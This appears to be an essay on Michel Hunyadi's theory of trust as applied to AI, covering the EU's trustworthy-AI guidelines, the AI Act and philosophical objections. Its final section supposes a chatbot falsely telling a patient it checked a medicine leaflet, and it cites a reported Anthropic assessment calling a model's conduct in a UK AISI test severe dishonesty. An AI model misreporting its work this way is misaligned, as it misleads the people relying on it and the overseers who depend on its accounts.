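| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions about the system, and someone can step in or decide not to use it |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system resists attacks, gives accurate results and has a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data and control its quality and who has access to it |
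| Transparency | Developers document and explain the system, and people know when they are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Designers avoid unfair bias and make the system usable for people of all ages and abilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider energy use and the effects on social relations and democracy |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress |

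The experts took their glossary's definition of trust from earlier research. It defines trust as beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both. The experts conceded that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and explained that they also had in mind the people and processes behind an AI system. Hunyadi would count everything in this definition as a motivation to trust. A person can believe that a system is competent, and be willing to depend on it, without ever using it.

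Conversely, some people use AI that they are unwilling to trust. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth of respondents must have used it without being willing to trust it. By Hunyadi's definition, these people trust AI whenever they act on its output, even if they say they don't.

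Lawmakers adopted the experts' vocabulary in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation. Its purposes, listed in Article 1, include improving the internal market, promoting the "uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The preamble restates the seven requirements as non-binding principles, but several are also legal duties for the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. These companies must control the quality of their data, explain to buyers how the system works, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure.

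The Act entered into force in August 2024 but takes effect in stages, and part of it still does not apply at the end of 2026. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

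In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticised the Act's use of "trustworthy". They argue that lawmakers confused trustworthy systems with systems whose risks are acceptable, and that nobody knows whether citizens will respond with trust. Hunyadi's distinction helps to explain why an official finding of acceptable risk may not lead to trust. Like a quality label, the finding is one more motivation to trust, and it raises the same regress about who certifies the certifier.

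### Hunyadi on AI and European ethics

Hunyadi seems never to have discussed the 2019 guidelines by name. His books of 2020 and 2023 contain only short remarks on AI, and he wrote about it at greater length after ChatGPT was released. In *Déclaration universelle des droits de l'esprit humain* (2024), he proposes making the human mind part of the common heritage of humanity, a status that a United Nations convention gave to the deep seabed in 1982.

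In this book, Hunyadi grants that chatbots respond sensibly to what people say, which Descartes thought no machine could do, but he denies that this gives them minds. A person crossing the road guides her steps by a situation that does not yet exist, in which she has reached the other side. Hunyadi calls this ability "counterfactuality" and holds that AI lacks it by design, because AI can process only existing data and people have to set its goals.

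This claim about what machines can do is now out of date. AI systems plan towards distant goals, choose intermediate goals and prove theorems that no mathematician had proved. Hunyadi can still say that a person set the final goal, but that is a much smaller difference than the one he describes.

In 2023 Hunyadi wrote that trust rests on something that has not happened yet, which only a mind can grasp. He does not draw the consequence that AI cannot trust anyone if it has no access to what does not yet exist. This would not mean that people cannot trust AI, since people can trust a bridge even though it cannot trust them.

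The 2024 book also attacks what Hunyadi calls the "official" European ethics of digital technology. In his account, companies that need an ethics charter copy one another and the EU, which was itself unprepared for the new technology and copied the four principles of American bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The EU added only transparency or explicability, and Hunyadi thinks this addition also secretly imitates medicine, where trust between patient and carer depends on explanation.

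His main example is a declaration on digital rights and principles that the EU published in January 2023, but the history fits the 2019 guidelines at least as well. Three of the experts' four principles have close counterparts in bioethics, and the fourth is explicability. *AI4People*, a 2018 paper by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, had openly combined the bioethical principles with explicability. Floridi, a philosopher whom Hunyadi cites, belonged to the expert group.

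Hunyadi's complaint about what the principles leave out matters more than their history, since a borrowed principle can still be a good one. He argues that the EU protects people only as users of digital technology and never asks whether they should have to use it. He thinks the phrase "human-centred digital transition" shows this, because it takes the transition for granted and leaves people to adapt. The AI Act's aim of promoting the "uptake" of AI supports his reading.

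Hunyadi also compares the launch of ChatGPT with that of a medicine. A new drug must pass trials and be approved by independent bodies before it can be sold, but ChatGPT was released to the whole world at once. He wants an international authority, which would have delayed ChatGPT's release by setting conditions for it, but would not have banned it. He thinks the AI Act came too late, was influenced by lobbyists, and deals only with users' individual rights.

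This criticism is partly unfair. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Makers of high-risk systems will also have to assess them before selling them, though most may do this themselves. But a company can still release a general-purpose chatbot in Europe without prior approval, so the comparison with medicines holds for the product Hunyadi had in mind.

In March 2026 he launched an open letter, *IA : Levons-nous pour protéger l’esprit humain*, for the campaign Rise for the Mind. He acknowledges the "immense" benefits of AI and says that current rules, such as the EU's, protect users' data without protecting users from the effects of the technological ecosystem. That overlooks the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, which isn't a rule about data. He doesn't discuss trust in AI in either the letter or the 2024 book, and in neither does he retract his view that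 people trust things as well as persons.

### Dependence and the ethics of rights

Hunyadi calls the EU's approach the ethics of rights (*éthique des droits*), an ethics that aims only to prevent wrongs to individuals. In 2015 he called it "petite éthique" (small ethics) because it does not deal with society as a whole. He adopted the politer name in 2023 out of regard for the historical importance of human rights.

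In *Faire confiance à la confiance*, Hunyadi argues that this ethics accompanies people's dependence on digital systems without countering it. Cybersecurity and individual rights leave in place an arrangement in which machines dictate what users must do and track whether they comply. He calls these protections accomplices because they make the arrangement safer and more pleasant, and so harder to notice. In the extreme case he describes, machines take over the whole life of the mind while respecting everybody's rights, and no ethics charter gives grounds to object.

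Most of the seven requirements fit this description. People can depend on a robust system with less worry, and privacy rules let them hand over their data more calmly. The fairness requirement brings in users whom a badly designed system would have shut out. The transparency requirement means a caller may learn that she is talking to a machine, but there may still be nobody else to talk to. Accountability does more. Hunyadi says that depending on machines means depending on the people who program them. Audits and redress make those people answer for their work and give users a remedy, but they don't give users a way to opt out of the system.

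Human oversight and societal well-being are harder for Hunyadi to fit into his argument. The experts' idea of oversight includes the power to decide not to use an AI system in a given situation. On well-being, they warn that constant exposure to social AI could change people's relationships and weaken their social skills, which is very close to Hunyadi's own concern. An assessor who applied these two requirements to his fully automated society would find plenty to object to.

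But the experts ask developers only to monitor and consider such social effects, and lawmakers weakened the requirement further in the AI Act, which leaves well-being largely to voluntary codes of conduct. The Act does more about oversight. It requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to disregard its output and know that people tend to rely on it too much. This counters dependence within a particular task but doesn't help a citizen who can reach the tax office only through a website. Hunyadi's argument therefore works better against the Act than against the guidelines.

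Even there, "accomplices" is too strong. Good brakes also make people more comfortable about depending on cars, and nobody would want worse brakes so that drivers could feel their dependence. A hospital patient whose life depends on an automatic pump needs the pump to be robust. Hunyadi himself calls the EU's attempt to enforce fundamental rights heroic. He wants a further institution to decide which kinds of dependence a society should accept, and the seven requirements don't prevent that.

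### The argument from intentions

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the expert group, attacked the guidelines' central term as soon as they came out. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), an article for the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, he called trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, because only human beings can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He thought the phrase was a marketing story from industry. He counted only four ethicists among the group's 52 members, and said the group had watered down the "red lines" he had helped draft on matters such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

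Mark Ryan developed the philosophical objection in *In AI We Trust* (2020). On accounts like Baier's, trust requires good will, and AI has no feelings towards anybody. Other philosophers hold that trusting someone means expecting them to do what they ought to do, and nobody can hold an AI system responsible for failing in a duty. On a "rational" account, people trust whatever they can predict well enough from its past performance. AI can meet this standard, but Ryan thinks it describes reliance, not trust. He also warns that people who call AI trustworthy treat it as if it were human and draw attention away from those who build and use it.

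Hunyadi could accept almost all of this about machines and still reject the conclusion. For him, the driver on the two-way road trusts the other driver when she drives on, even though she knows nothing of his intentions, including whether he wants to die.

The example of the oncoming driver shows that people can trust someone without knowing his intentions, but Hunyadi needs to show that they can trust something that has none. The driver is still a person with a duty to keep to his side, and a court can hold him responsible if he doesn't. For trust in things without intentions, Hunyadi has to turn to the floor and the alarm clock, and Ryan would say that we merely rely on those.

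A variation that Hunyadi does not use strengthens his case. Suppose that the oncoming car has dark windows and may be driving itself, as robotaxis in several cities now do. The driver still expects the same thing of it, steers the same way and runs the same risk. On Ryan's view, she may be trusting if a person is at the wheel but can only be relying if not, although she cannot tell which and does not need to. That distinction is odd as a way to understand her action, though it makes much more sense for deciding whom to blame after a crash.

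Ryan's warning about responsibility holds in any case, and Hunyadi's work supports it. His definition of trust does not imply that a machine can be responsible for what it does, but he describes how people who have transferred their trust to a technical system treat its failures as mere incidents and stop looking for anyone to blame.

Other philosophers defend trust in AI without going as far as Hunyadi. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò, in *Trust does not need to be human* (2021), argue that a doctor trusts a medical AI system when she relies on it with little monitoring or control. The system does not need feelings to be trusted in this way. Their account also allows for degrees of trust, since a doctor who checks every result trusts the system less than a colleague who checks none. Hunyadi cannot easily account for this difference, because on his definition both doctors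 make the bet as soon as they act.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), Juan Manuel Durán and Giorgia Pozzi survey the dispute and describe trust in general as reliance plus some extra factor. Much of the debate is about what that factor is and whether AI can have it. Ferrario and his colleagues think it is that the person who trusts does not check. Ryan thinks it is good will or responsibility, which the machine would have to possess. Hunyadi takes an extreme position in the debate, because he thinks trust needs no extra factor.

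### A dose from a chatbot

Suppose a patient forgets her evening blood-pressure tablet and asks a chatbot what to do. It advises her to take two the next evening, and she does, although the leaflet in the box warns against it.

Her behavioural expectation is that the chatbot will give the advice a competent pharmacist would give to someone in her condition. She makes the bet when she swallows the tablets. Until then she risks only a false belief. Evidence of reliability, such as good past answers, the model's published scores on medical exams or a certificate, can motivate her to trust the chatbot, but it does not establish that this particular answer takes account of her kidneys.

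If she falls ill, whether anyone has betrayed her depends on who gave their word. The company has betrayed her if it falsely told users that it had tested the chatbot on questions about doses. Her doctor has too if he recommended the chatbot and falsely assured her that he had tried it. If the company had clearly told her not to use it for medical advice, she has lost her bet, but it is hard to say that the company betrayed her. Hunyadi overlooks one way the transparency requirement matters here. A company that has to state what its system can and cannot do is giving its word, and its customers can hold it to that.

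It is less clear whether the chatbot itself could betray her. Suppose it told her "I have checked the leaflet" when it had not. A pharmacist who did this would be lying. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic called the conduct of one of its own models in a UK AI Security Institute test "a severe form of dishonesty", which casts doubt on the idea that machines only malfunction.

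Hunyadi has not said whether a machine can give its word. If creating an expectation with words is enough, the chatbot gave its word and then betrayed the patient. But in the 2023 book he classes explicit commitments under trust between persons, and a person who gives her word can later face reproach and make amends. On that reading, the patient was right to say she trusted the chatbot, but she has to take her complaint to the company.
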